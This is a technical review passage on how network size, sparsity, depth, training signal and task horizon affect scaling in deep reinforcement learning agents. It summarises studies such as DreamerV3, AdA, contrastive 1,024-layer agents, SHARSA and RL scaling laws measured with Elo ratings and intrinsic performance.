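Gradual pruning starts with a full network and repeatedly sets the smallest weights to zero during training. Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro applied it to value-based agents in 2024. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar and Castro, 2025) reports that enlarging the convolutional layers normally hurt these agents, but with pruning, the gains grew with the size of the original network. In their own tests, Sokar and Castro began pruning after 8 million of 200 million steps and stopped at 160 million, having removed 90% of the weights.

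Choosing which weights to remove may not be necessary. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) permanently removed random connections before training, taking a larger share from wide layers than from narrow ones. They used SimBa's network with SAC and DDPG on four of the hardest simulated robot tasks. These agents learn from physical measurements, so they have no convolutional encoder whose output needs flattening.

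Dense SimBa networks stopped improving at about 17 million parameters and got worse beyond that size. A network of about 109 million parameters did better the more connections the researchers removed, up to 90%, the most they tested. Its returns were as much as 40% higher than those of the dense version. With 90% removed, it had about 11 million trainable weights left. The default network, with 4.5 million parameters, improved slightly with light pruning, but heavy pruning left it with too few weights and made it perform much worse.

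Ma and colleagues also found that large sparse networks beat smaller dense ones with the same number of trainable weights, so the arrangement of the weights mattered as well as their number. The large dense critics had more dormant units and a lower effective rank, and resetting them improved their returns considerably. Resets did not help the large sparse networks, which suggests that these networks had not lost their plasticity.

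Sparsity may also make up for a learning rate that is too high for a wide network, because a unit with fewer inputs changes its output less at each update. Dense networks with retuned learning rates would be a useful comparison. Changing the optimiser instead of removing connections also seems to work, since Creus Castanyer's team improved an even larger SimBa critic this way.

### Does one layer explain all these fixes?

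Sokar and Castro argue that the remedies for image-based agents all work by shrinking the connection between the encoder and the dense layers, or by giving it more structure. They made every layer of Rainbow's network four times as wide, and in a second network they enlarged only this connection until the parameter counts matched. The two networks lost almost the same amount of performance. Dormant units were common in the dense layer and rare in the encoder.

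Next they applied three methods of removing weights, either throughout the network or only at the connection. All three worked better at the connection alone, which is hard to explain if sparsity helps simply by making a network less dense.

Their own remedy is global average pooling, the averaging step described above. For each filter c, the network computes

g_c = (1 / HW) · Σ F_c(i, j)

where F_c(i, j) is the filter's output at row i and column j of a grid with H rows and W columns. The method has no weights to learn. It discards the position of each feature, which seems a serious loss in a game, but a deep encoder can record some of that information in the features themselves.

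On the same 20 Atari games, pooling let Rainbow benefit from a wider dense layer, and from an extra dense layer that made the ordinary network worse. After 100 million steps, pooling outperformed Soft MoE with one expert, three kinds of sparse training, weight decay and layer normalisation. It was also the fastest method. Pooling improved enlarged agents across all 60 Atari games, on Procgen, and in the test with 100,000 interactions.

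This is strong evidence about wide value-based agents that learn from images. However, one of Sokar and Castro's experiments suggests that the connection's size is not the only problem there. Performance improved greatly when they added layers to the encoder and kept the wide dense layer after it. Better features can apparently make a large connection easier to train.

Flattening cannot explain the scaling problems of agents without an image encoder, and Sokar and Castro acknowledge that their findings may not extend to those agents. Ma and colleagues' large SimBa networks got worse with size although they had no flattened grid, and removing random connections still helped them. Even among image-based agents, Creus Castanyer's team improved deep networks by adding connections from the encoder's output to every later layer. Flattening looks like a flaw specific to image-based agents, in addition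 to a more general difficulty with training large value networks.

A later study helps locate the general difficulty by enlarging one part of an agent at a time. In *Rethinking the Role of Dynamic Sparse Training for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) studied MR.Q, an agent whose parts learn from different signals. Its encoder learns to predict the reward, the next state and whether the episode will end, its critic learns by bootstrapping, and its actor learns from the critic. They used the two hardest simulated robot tasks, with eight runs per setting. They tried several network designs, each with dense training and with four methods that keep 60% of the connections out of use for some or all of training.

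The encoder kept improving as it grew roughly a thousandfold with ordinary dense training, as long as it had layer normalisation, skip connections and a smoother alternative to ReLU. Dense critics got much worse at large sizes with most designs, and even the best design did not fully prevent the decline. The most reliable remedy was to keep the critic sparse but change its connections during training, by dropping small weights and adding connections with large gradients. Actors did better with a fixed set of connections, perhaps because changing them disrupts the policy.

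The researchers report that treating each part of the agent differently allowed stable training with up to 362 million parameters. The contrast between the encoder and the critic is more informative than this total, because both learned the same tasks within the same agent. A large dense critic did not work well even when a large encoder gave it good features.

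## Does size pay only when the task and training signal are rich enough?

MR.Q's encoder, which learned to predict the next state as well as the reward, kept improving with size, while its bootstrapping critic usually got worse. This fits an old argument that reinforcement learning gives a network too little information to use many parameters. On this view, a large agent needs either a denser training signal or more varied tasks.

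### How much information does a reward carry?

*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agent may get a single reward after a long sequence of observations, which provides very few bits of feedback for each parameter it must set. The paper traces this argument to a 2016 talk by the computer scientist Yann LeCun. The usual conclusion is that large systems should learn mainly by self-supervision, which means predicting some parts of the data from others, and use reinforcement learning only for fine-tuning.

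Suppose an episode succeeds with probability p and the agent gets no other reward. The average information in the outcome, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Learning whether an episode succeeded or failed provides, on average, 1 bit of information when the two outcomes are equally likely, but only about 0.011 bits when one episode in a thousand succeeds. An agent early in training that nearly always fails therefore learns almost nothing from each episode. An agent that has to predict the next screen gets far more feedback, since even a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers.

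The number of bits in the training signal is not enough to explain when larger networks help, though. CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification dataset, has 50,000 training labels drawn from ten classes, which carry at most about 166,000 bits, yet networks with millions of weights learn it well. Language models trained on whether their answers are right or wrong also get at most one bit per attempt, although they start from pretrained weights. Many of the simulated robot tasks on which larger agents failed give a reward at every step.

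The argument is more convincing when limited to sparse rewards. If the reward is zero on nearly every step, a bootstrapped target comes almost entirely from the critic's own estimate.

### DreamerV3 and prediction

DreamerV3 gets a denser signal by learning to predict its observations. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues described the agent in a 2023 preprint and, with larger networks, in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (*Nature*, 2025). Most of its parameters are in a world model, a network that compresses each observation into a short code and predicts the next code from the previous ones and the action. The model also learns to reconstruct each observation from its code and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

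The actor and critic then practise only on short sequences that the world model generates. The critic still bootstraps, but with a classification loss. With the same settings for every task, the agent handled more than 150 tasks. It was also the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a hand-designed sequence of easier tasks.

For the *Nature* version, the researchers trained agents of six sizes, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, on the survival game Crafter and a 3D navigation task. Larger agents scored higher and needed less experience. In a separate test, the researchers stopped either the reconstruction error or the reward and value errors from shaping the world model's features. Performance fell much more without the reconstruction signal.

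These results support the idea that a dense training signal helps larger networks, but they do not isolate its effect. The scaling test covered only two tasks and enlarged the whole agent, not just the world model. DreamerV3 also uses normalisation and a classification loss, which both helped large critics that did not predict observations.

### AdA and varied tasks

AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, is a better test of whether large networks need varied tasks. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind trained it in XLand 2.0, a generator of simulated 3D worlds (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). Each task combines a landscape, a goal such as holding a black cube, and rules that turn some objects into others when they meet. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several trials at each task and keeps its memory between trials, so it can improve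 without changing its weights.

The researchers compared agents of seven sizes, from 41 million to 533 million parameters. They widened the transformer that serves as the agent's memory, to as many as 265 million parameters, but kept it at six layers. Scores are relative to those of an agent with extra training on the test tasks. With one trial per task, the median score rose from about 0.5 for the smallest agent to about 0.65 for the largest. With 13 trials, it rose from about 0.77 to 0.95. Size made the most difference on the tasks where agents did worst.

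Bauer and colleagues trained agents of two sizes on a pool of 200 million tasks and on a pool of 25 billion. Both sizes did better with the larger pool, but the larger agent improved more.

To test variety separately from quantity, the researchers replaced the 4,000 landscapes in the smaller pool with a single empty room and 5,000 arrangements of objects. The goals and rules stayed the same. Performance kept rising in the varied worlds up to 75 million transformer parameters, the largest size in this test, but fell beyond 42 million in the empty room.

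This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers list only one size above 42 million for the empty room, so the decline depends on a single comparison. They also evaluated each group of agents on its own kind of task. All the agents began by imitating a teacher, but the empty-room teacher came from more than six generations of earlier agents, while the other teacher had trained from scratch. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the teacher from that of the tasks.

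### Why did the largest AdA agent need a teacher?

The teacher was essential at large sizes. For the first 4 billion frames, the student chose its own actions but also trained to match the teacher's probability for every possible action at every step. This method, called distillation, adds a term to the loss that measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

An agent with 265 million transformer parameters did poorly after training for 22 billion frames without a teacher, far worse than an agent with 23 million parameters. The large agent clearly beat the small one when it had a 23-million-parameter teacher.

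A teacher supplies much more information per step than a reward, so this result fits the argument that larger networks need a rich training signal. But distillation also helped when student and teacher were the same size, even after the researchers counted the teacher's experience towards the total. They suspect that agents trained from scratch form bad features early on and struggle to replace them. That would be a form of primacy bias, and a large network might need a teacher to avoid forming those features rather than to make up for how little information rewards carry.

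### Was the largest AdA agent worth its compute?

In the comparisons of AdA's size, every agent trained for the same number of steps, so larger agents used more compute. With a fixed budget of 2 × 10²⁰ operations, the smallest agent could take 97 billion learning steps and the largest only 5 billion. At that budget, performance peaked at a middle size of 141 million total parameters.

Bauer and colleagues estimate that their largest agent used about 27 billion operations per frame to choose actions and 4.4 billion to learn. From the smallest agent to the largest, the compute used to choose an action rose 37-fold, while the compute used to learn rose less than fourfold. The researchers suspect that their hardware handled single requests for actions inefficiently. Larger agents still did better when only the compute used to learn was counted.

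AdA therefore benefited from a larger network for a given number of steps, but the best size for a given amount of compute depends on whether that amount includes the compute used for acting.

### Contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers

Wang and colleagues trained agents to reach goals, such as a place in a maze, without learning from rewards at all. They used contrastive reinforcement learning, an algorithm from 2022 in which the critic has two networks. One turns a state and an action into a list of 64 numbers, φ(s, a), and the other turns a goal into another list, ψ(g). The critic's score is higher when the two lists are closer together:

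f(s, a, g) = −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖

For each record i in a batch, the right goal gᵢ is a state that the agent reached later in the same episode. Goals from other episodes serve as wrong answers. Training minimises the InfoNCE loss,

−log [exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gⱼ)]

The critic is trained on a classification problem in which it has to pick out the right goal. Suppose there are three goals, with the right one at distance 1 and the others at distances 3 and 4. The critic then gives the right goal a probability of 84%, and the loss is 0.17. Moving the right goal closer or the others further away lowers the loss. The actor learns to choose actions that score highly for the goal it has to reach.

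Every record supplies a right answer, even if the agent never reached its assigned goal. Picking the right goal out of 512, the usual batch size here, provides up to log₂ 512 = 9 bits per record. The right answer comes from the recorded episode rather than the critic, so there is no bootstrapping. The method therefore both makes the signal denser and removes moving value targets, and either change could explain why larger networks work.

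Wang and colleagues deepened the actor and both critic networks together and tested them on ten simulated tasks. The networks use skip connections around blocks of four layers, with layer normalisation and Swish, a smooth alternative to ReLU. The score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near its goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing task | 308 | 762 |
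| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The paper reports a 1,051-fold improvement in the last row, but the ratio is that large mainly because the shallow agent almost never reached the goal. The deep agent still spent only 6% of its time there.

### Depth thresholds and batch size

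Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. In the ant's big maze, the jump came at 8 layers. The humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal with 4 layers, but walked upright with 16. In the U-shaped maze, it still collapsed near the wall with 64 layers, but learned to vault over the wall with 256.

Scores in that maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, although only the critic's networks were that deep. The researchers kept the actor at 512 layers because its loss exploded at the start of training when it had 1,024. Training took 134 hours, compared with about 3 hours for the 4-layer agent.

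These agents are very deep but not especially large. If the layers kept the standard width of 256 units, a 1,024-layer network would have about 67 million weights. In small networks, depth also mattered more than parameter count. On three tasks, going from 4 to 8 layers helped more than widening the 4-layer network to 2,048 units, even though the wider network had about 32 times as many hidden weights as the 8-layer one.

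Larger batches made little difference with 4 layers but helped more as the network grew deeper. Wang and colleagues suggest that small networks had hidden the benefit of large batches in earlier work. With this loss, however, a larger batch makes the gradient less noisy and also gives the critic more wrong goals to rule out. Doubling the batch can add as much as one bit of information per record, so the result may not carry over to ordinary value learning.

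Deeper agents also gathered better data. In one test, a collector agent gathered all the experience, and a deep and a shallow network learned from it without acting. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. A large network was useful only if the data covered enough of the environment, and the shallow collector did not explore widely enough to supply such data.

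### Where depth did not help

SAC and TD3, a similar actor-critic method, gained nothing from more than four layers on these goal-reaching tasks. This suggests that the learning objective explains why depth helped the contrastive agents, but the cause could be denser feedback, the absence of bootstrapping, or both. The deep contrastive agents beat every other method on eight of the ten tasks. In the other two, both humanoid mazes, SAC learned faster at first, but the contrastive agent eventually performed about as well.

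The contrastive objective was not enough by itself either. When agents learned from stored data with the same objective, going from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance in two of three environments and helped slightly in the third. These agents could not use their greater capacity to find better data. Goal-conditioned imitation, which learns to copy recorded actions for a given goal, improved with depth on the easy arm task and one stored dataset. Ordinary imitation did not benefit from depth in its one test, and neither did QRL, another method for learning distances to goals.

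A later test suggests that many of the layers contributed little. *ANCRe* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) replaced the usual skip connections with learned ones, so that each block receives a weighted average of the outputs of all earlier blocks, with weights trained alongside the rest of the network. It compared networks of 16 and 64 layers on four goal-reaching tasks, using the same contrastive algorithm and 100 million steps. With learned connections, 16 layers matched or beat an ordinary 64-layer network. The depth at which an agent acquires a skill therefore depends partly on how its layers connect, and an ordinary deep network may use more computation than necessary to get the same result.

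### Imitation and stored data

Some of the largest agents of the early 2020s avoided many of these problems by learning from recorded behavior. Gato, which Reed, Zolna and colleagues introduced in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), had about 1.2 billion parameters and learned to imitate recorded actions from hundreds of tasks, including games, image captioning and robot control. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) used networks of up to 200 million parameters to predict actions in recorded Atari games. The networks also received a target return, so they could learn from bad play and then imitate good play. In both studies, larger networks performed better.

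These agents train much like language models. The recorded action is a fixed right answer at every step, the data do not change as the policy does, and there is no bootstrapping. The agent also does not have to explore to find good behavior, because someone has already collected examples of it. Their success shows that large networks can represent policies for many tasks, but it is weak evidence that an agent could learn those policies from its own rewards.

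Offline Q-learning learns from a fixed dataset but keeps one of the difficulties, learning values by bootstrapping. In *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes* (2023), Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues trained one network on 40 Atari games, and performance rose with size up to 80 million parameters. The agent also learned to play better than the games in its dataset, which imitation alone does not normally achieve. Larger networks can therefore help even with bootstrapping. But the researchers also used a classification loss and normalised the network's features, and Farebrother's team later found that networks trained with squared error stopped benefiting from size in a similar test.

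### Long tasks defeated larger networks

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* that these results came from agents that learned more tasks, not necessarily harder ones. They tested whether more data and larger networks would also help on very long tasks, in which simulated robots had to rearrange eight cubes, solve puzzles with 20 or 24 buttons, or walk through a giant maze.

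The setup removed most other obstacles. Agents received exact physical measurements instead of images and learned from up to one billion recorded steps per environment, about 1,000 times the usual amount. The recordings covered a wide range of behavior, and the researchers removed test goals that might have required agents to go beyond the recorded behavior.

Park and colleagues tested four methods: two that use bootstrapping, a contrastive method, and imitation. None solved all four tasks even with a billion steps of data, and all of them failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Their success rates often stopped rising well below 100%. The same methods generally improved with more data on easier versions with two cubes or 16 buttons. Neither a rich dataset nor a dense training signal was enough, since imitation has a target action at every step and also fell short.

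The researchers then enlarged SAC+BC, a version of SAC that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Their largest network had 591 million parameters, about 35 times as many as the smallest in the comparison. It did somewhat better on some tasks but mastered none of them, and larger networks sometimes did worse. The researchers lowered the learning rate for the largest network. They could not test larger ones because a run already took eight days.

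Several remedies from other agents were also not enough. All the networks already used layer normalisation. Transformers, more critics, weight decay, larger batches and five times as many updates helped on some tasks at most, and HL-Gauss brought no significant gain in early trials.

### How errors build up over a long task

Park and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the horizon. Suppose each bootstrapped target adds an error of ε in the same direction. The value of a state k steps from the end then has an error of

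eₖ = ε + γeₖ₋₁ = ε(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

Without discounting, the accumulated error after k steps is kε. If ε is 0.1, the error grows from 0.1 near the end to about 410 over 4,096 steps. Discounting with γ = 0.99 limits the error to 10, but a reward 1,000 steps away then counts for only 0.004% of its original value.

An n-step return reduces the number of links in the chain. If each target contains 64 real rewards before it uses the critic, 4,096 steps require 64 bootstrapped estimates. With the same ε, the error at the start is 6.4 instead of 410. This calculation is close to a worst case, because errors that vary in direction would partly cancel.

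To test the idea, the researchers built a task called combination lock. The agent moves through a line of states and chooses between two actions in each. The right action moves it forward one step, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses one point per step until it reaches the end. The task needs no image recognition, and the dataset covers all the states evenly.

As the line grew from 256 to 4,096 states, performance fell faster for ordinary DQN than for a version with 64-step returns. Both fitted their training targets about equally well, but ordinary DQN's value estimates were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the end. A critic can therefore have a low training loss and still be badly wrong. Using a larger network, lowering the learning rate or updating the target network more slowly helped little or not at all.

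In this task, such errors can also make the agent choose the wrong action. A wrong action just before the end sets the agent back thousands of steps, but in the first state it loses only one step because the agent is already at the start. The value errors are therefore largest where the two actions differ least in value. If the critic overestimates both actions equally, their ranking stays correct, but a difference of more than one point between the errors can reverse it.

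### Shortening the horizon

Adding n-step returns to SAC+BC without changing the network size improved its final performance and its gains from extra data on many of the robot tasks. This is stronger evidence for the horizon explanation than the contrast between easy and hard versions, because going from two cubes to eight lengthens the task but also creates many more possible arrangements.

A long task can also be hard for the policy, even if the values are right, because the best next action may depend on the entire route to a distant goal. Park and colleagues split this problem between one policy that chooses a nearby subgoal and another that chooses actions to reach it. This let imitation make some progress with eight cubes, where ordinary imitation had failed completely.

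Their own method, SHARSA, shortens the horizon for both the values and the policy. One network proposes several subgoals that resemble those in the data, a critic trained on n-step returns picks the best, and a second policy imitates the actions that lead to it. SHARSA and a variant of it were the only methods to make meaningful progress on all four tasks, using networks of the original size.

Shortening the horizon has limits. An n-step return includes the rewards that followed the recorded actions, so it works best when those actions were nearly optimal over short stretches. No method mastered all four tasks, and more data did not always improve the results.

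The gains still support the narrower argument about the training signal. N-step returns left the dataset unchanged, but each target contained more real rewards and depended less often on the critic's own estimates. On these tasks, that helped more than adding hundreds of millions of parameters.

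## Can the benefit of a larger agent be predicted?

Park's team had to train their largest network for eight days at a time to learn that it would still fail on long tasks. With a reliable scaling law, they could have estimated the result from smaller networks. But an agent's return usually changes less smoothly than a language model's loss, so researchers first had to find a smoother measure.

### Why return is hard to extrapolate

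In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter from the Procgen games, the agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 more for reaching the end of the level. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that it takes some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more skill to average 15 or 20. The return therefore rises unevenly with training compute, even if the agent's skill grows steadily. If the bonus were 100 points, the same agents playing the same way would show a sudden jump in return once they began to finish levels.

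Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to fit a straight line to mean return plotted against the logarithm of compute. On StarPilot, the line fitted the small runs but predicted larger ones poorly. On Craftax, a survival game, it did not fit even the small runs.

### Elo ratings in board games

In a two-player game, researchers can measure strength by who beats whom. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rank players, gives each player a rating. A player who is d points ahead of an opponent has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of

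1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64%, and a lead of 400 to 91%.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. Its network guides a search through possible moves and is then trained to predict the results of the search and the games. Jones varied the depth and width of the networks, the length of training, and the size of the board, from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9.

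Between random and perfect play, the best rating at each level of compute rose by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute. By the Elo formula, an agent with twice its opponent's training compute is about 150 points ahead and wins 70% of games, which Jones rounds to two-thirds. Moving to the next board size lowered the best rating at the same compute by about 430 Elo, so perfect play required about seven times as much compute. Trends on the small boards predicted those on larger boards well. Jones also found that an agent with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search compute.

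This law predicts the effect of compute, because it uses the best agent at each compute budget, whatever its size. Neumann and Gros (2022) measured the effect of size in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. They trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, a game of five in a row on a board with rotating quarters. The agents' hidden layers were between 4 and 256 units wide. All agents trained for 10,000 steps, and each configuration had six runs.

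An agent's playing strength s can be calculated from its Elo rating using Elo = 400 log₁₀ s. Strength grew as N^0.88 in Connect Four and N^0.87 in Pentago, where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the number of parameters therefore made an agent about 1.84 times as strong, which gave it an expected score of 65% against the smaller agent. The trend flattened only as agents approached perfect play.

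When the researchers chose the best network for each compute budget C, strength grew as C^0.55 in both games. Setting the two expressions for Connect Four equal gives the compute-optimal size:

N^0.88 ∝ C^0.55, so N ∝ C^(0.55/0.88) ≈ C^0.62

The sizes of the best agents closely matched this prediction. If the same law held for Go and chess, DeepMind's original AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero networks could have been up to 100 times larger with the same compute. Neumann and Gros caution that those agents used a different type of network and played much larger games.

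All the agents in these comparisons also searched 300 steps per move, so the larger networks used more compute while playing. In a separate test on Connect Four, every agent had the same compute per move. Ratings still rose with size among the smaller networks, but this trend did not hold among the larger ones.

### Intrinsic performance

An agent that plays alone has no opponents, so it can't be given an Elo rating. Hilton and colleagues instead measured each agent by its intrinsic performance, the minimum compute with which any model in the same family can reach the same average return.

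Suppose training an agent to reach a return of 15 takes at least 10¹⁵ operations, and reaching 20 takes at least 2 × 10¹⁵. An agent that scores 20 has an intrinsic performance of 2 × 10¹⁵, even if its own training used 10¹⁶ operations. Going from 15 to 20 therefore doubles intrinsic performance, regardless of how many points the designers assigned to that improvement.

The best agent at each budget has an intrinsic performance equal to its training compute by definition, so that relationship is not a discovery. The useful result is how far agents fall short when they are too large or too small for their budget. The researchers fitted this law:

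I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the number of interactions with the environment. The other symbols are positive constants. The left side falls as performance improves, much like a loss. The first term on the right is the shortfall from the network's limited size, and the second is the shortfall from limited experience.

The researchers tested the law in three domains, using PPO or a close relative of it:

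- In three Procgen games, each at two difficulty levels, the networks ranged from 1/64 to 8 times the usual number of parameters and trained for 200 million interactions.
- In a one-against-one version of Dota 2, the agent's recurrent network had between 8 and 4,096 units. Runs lasted from 13.6 billion to 82.6 billion interactions, with one random seed.
- In a toy task, the agent saw random handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and got a reward for each one it named correctly.

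The law fitted the learning curves closely once the researchers excluded the start of training. It also suggests that increasing size alone would have limited benefit. On the hard version of StarPilot, an infinitely wide network would match the final score of the largest trained network with about half as many interactions. It would still need 18 million interactions to average 20 points, about 10,000 times more than a human player needs. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because people already know how to recognise objects on a screen.

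Researchers can calculate intrinsic performance only for returns that some model has already reached, so it can help them choose the size of a larger agent but not predict its score.

Two of the environments had more natural measures of performance. In CoinRun, the agent either gets the coin or fails. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the ratio of failures to successes by a factor of about 2.5 on easy levels and 3 on hard ones. In Dota 2, the law roughly held for TrueSkill, a rating similar to Elo, though less well at the highest ratings.

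### How large should an agent be for its budget?

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of interactions. With suitable units, C = N · E, so E can be replaced with C/N:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c · N/C)^(α_E)

A larger network now lowers the first term but raises the second, because less compute remains for experience. At the best size, these effects cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

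α_N (N_c/N)^(α_N) = α_E (E_c · N/C)^(α_E)

Solving for N gives

N ∝ C^(α_E/(α_N + α_E))

On hard StarPilot, α_N was 0.453 and α_E was 0.533, which gives an exponent of 0.54. With ten times the compute, the network should therefore be 3.5 times as large and train on 2.9 times as many interactions.

The exponent varied from about 0.40 to 0.65 in the Procgen games and from 0.66 to 0.80 in the digit task, and was about 0.76 in Dota 2. With 1,000 times the compute, the best network is 16 times as large at an exponent of 0.40 but 190 times as large at 0.76.

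Hilton and colleagues do not trust the precise values of their exponents. They took snapshots at different points of the same training run, but each compute budget may need its own run and learning-rate schedule. In language modeling, an earlier estimate of the exponent fell from 0.73 to about 0.50 after Hoffmann's team used separate schedules. The true exponent may be near 0.5 in every domain, but the experiments are inconclusive. Some large agents also trained too briefly to reach the range where they were the best choice, and the researchers did not optimise the ratio of width to depth.

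Their formula can also include the compute used by the environment. If one step of a simulator takes as much compute as running a network with N_e parameters, the total compute is proportional to (N + N_e) · E. Shrinking the agent far below N_e saves little, because the simulator then uses most of the compute. The researchers conclude that training an agent from scratch is usually inefficient if its network takes much less compute to run than the environment does.

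### Why do some tasks need so much more training?

Two tasks can have similar exponents but require very different amounts of compute. The exponents for Dota 2 and the digit task were close, yet a model of the same size had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 to be compute-efficient. Except on the digit task, the best agent for a given amount of compute was consistently smaller than the best language or image model, sometimes by several orders of magnitude.

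Hilton and colleagues suspected that the horizon was partly responsible. The digit task let them test this because the digits were random, so each answer affected only its own reward. They made the algorithm credit each answer with later rewards as well, using a discount factor of

γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

Here h is the effective horizon, which they varied from 1 to 256. With h = 1, γ is zero and only the immediate reward counts. With a longer horizon, rewards for later answers add noise to the training signal. The researchers showed that the variance of the policy gradient is approximately

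a + b(h + 1/h − 2)

where a is the noise inherent in the task and b sets the cost of the longer horizon. The part in brackets is 0 when h = 1 and about 254 when h = 256. Since averaging over a batch c times larger reduces the variance by a factor of c, the number of interactions needed should grow roughly as a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h.

The number of interactions needed to reach 99% accuracy followed this pattern well, except with short horizons and large models. Suppose a task needs 1 million interactions plus 10,000 for each step of the horizon. Extending the horizon from 10 to 100 steps raises the requirement from 1.1 million to 2 million. Extending it from 1,000 to 10,000 steps raises the requirement from 11 million to 101 million, almost in proportion to the horizon.

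A longer horizon should therefore eventually increase the compute required for each model size without changing how fast the best size grows with compute. The fitted exponent for this growth fell from 0.80 at h = 1 to 0.66 at h = 256, but the large models had not trained long enough at long horizons, which probably made the exponent too low there.

These experiments used real rewards to judge each answer, so the difficulty came from noise rather than from the accumulating bootstrapping errors that Park's team studied. The task also required no exploration, whereas in most games an agent has to discover useful behavior before it can learn from the reward. The fitted line doesn't account for that exploration. The 2,000-fold gap between Dota 2 and the digit task may have several causes besides the horizon.

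### Testing the predictions on larger agents

A formula can fit existing runs well and still fail on larger ones, so Zheng and colleagues fitted formulas to small runs and checked them against runs with 10 and 100 times the compute. They trained A2C agents on StarPilot and Craftax.

The researchers wanted a smoother measure than return, so they computed Elo ratings for the agents, even though the agents never played each other. Every agent played the same 1,024 reserved versions of the game. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on a version won that match, and equal returns counted as a draw. The researchers calculated the ratings from all the win rates and set the rating of a random policy to zero. A return of 20 counts as one win whether the other agent's return is 19 or 5, so the size of a reward matters only when it changes the result of a match.

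The researchers searched for good batch sizes and learning rates with budgets of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations, then predicted the settings for 10¹⁷. On StarPilot, the predicted settings gave a return of 32.0, compared with 32.3 for the best settings found by a search at that budget. On Craftax, the returns were 63.5 and 64.8.

Next they trained networks of several widths at each compute budget, with ten runs per configuration. They defined a network's size as the number of operations it performs per frame during training. At each budget, they fitted a curve to the Elo ratings and took its peak as the best size. They then used the budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ to fit how the best size grew with compute, C. It grew as C^0.44 on StarPilot and C^0.43 on Craftax, and the highest rating rose by 241 and 224 Elo, respectively, for each tenfold increase in compute.

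On StarPilot, a tenfold increase in compute therefore means:

- a network 10^0.44 ≈ 2.8 times larger
- 10^0.56 ≈ 3.6 times as many frames
- 241 more Elo, or a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−241/400)) ≈ 80% against the earlier agent

The two growth factors multiply to 10, the increase in compute.

The size predictions worked well at 10¹⁸ operations. The predicted StarPilot network was 31% too large, but this lowered the rating by only 8 Elo points. On Craftax, the predicted size was only 3% off. The predicted ratings were 41 points too high on StarPilot and 45 points too low on Craftax.

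At 10¹⁹ operations, a hundred times the largest budget used for the fits, both predictions were about 80 points too high:

| Game | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo |
|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 2,267 | 2,186 |

An 80-point gap means the predicted agent would beat the real one about 61% of the time. The laws implied that the agents could have reached their actual ratings with less than half the compute.

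The Craftax result may also mean that the trend was slowing. When the budget rose from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations, agents of the predicted size gained 123 Elo instead of the expected 224. On StarPilot they gained 210 instead of 241. The researchers tried only one network size at the largest budget, so a poor choice of size might explain part of the shortfall. A single tenfold increase in budget is also too little evidence to establish a new trend.

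The largest Craftax agent scored 54.0%, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published result, but it trained on 135 billion frames and the earlier agent on 4 billion. Zheng and colleagues were trying to make the best use of compute, not data, so the higher score does not show that their agent learned more from each frame.

The measured growth in the best model size differs considerably between studies:

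| Study | Task | Exponent | Growth in size for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neumann and Gros | Connect Four and Pentago | 0.62 and 0.63 | 4.2 to 4.3 times |
| Hilton and colleagues | StarPilot, easy | 0.65 | 4.5 times |
| Hilton and colleagues | StarPilot, hard | 0.54 | 3.5 times |
| Hilton and colleagues | Dota 2 | 0.76 | 5.8 times |
| Zheng and colleagues | StarPilot | 0.44 | 2.8 times |
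| Zheng and colleagues | Craftax | 0.43 | 2.7 times |

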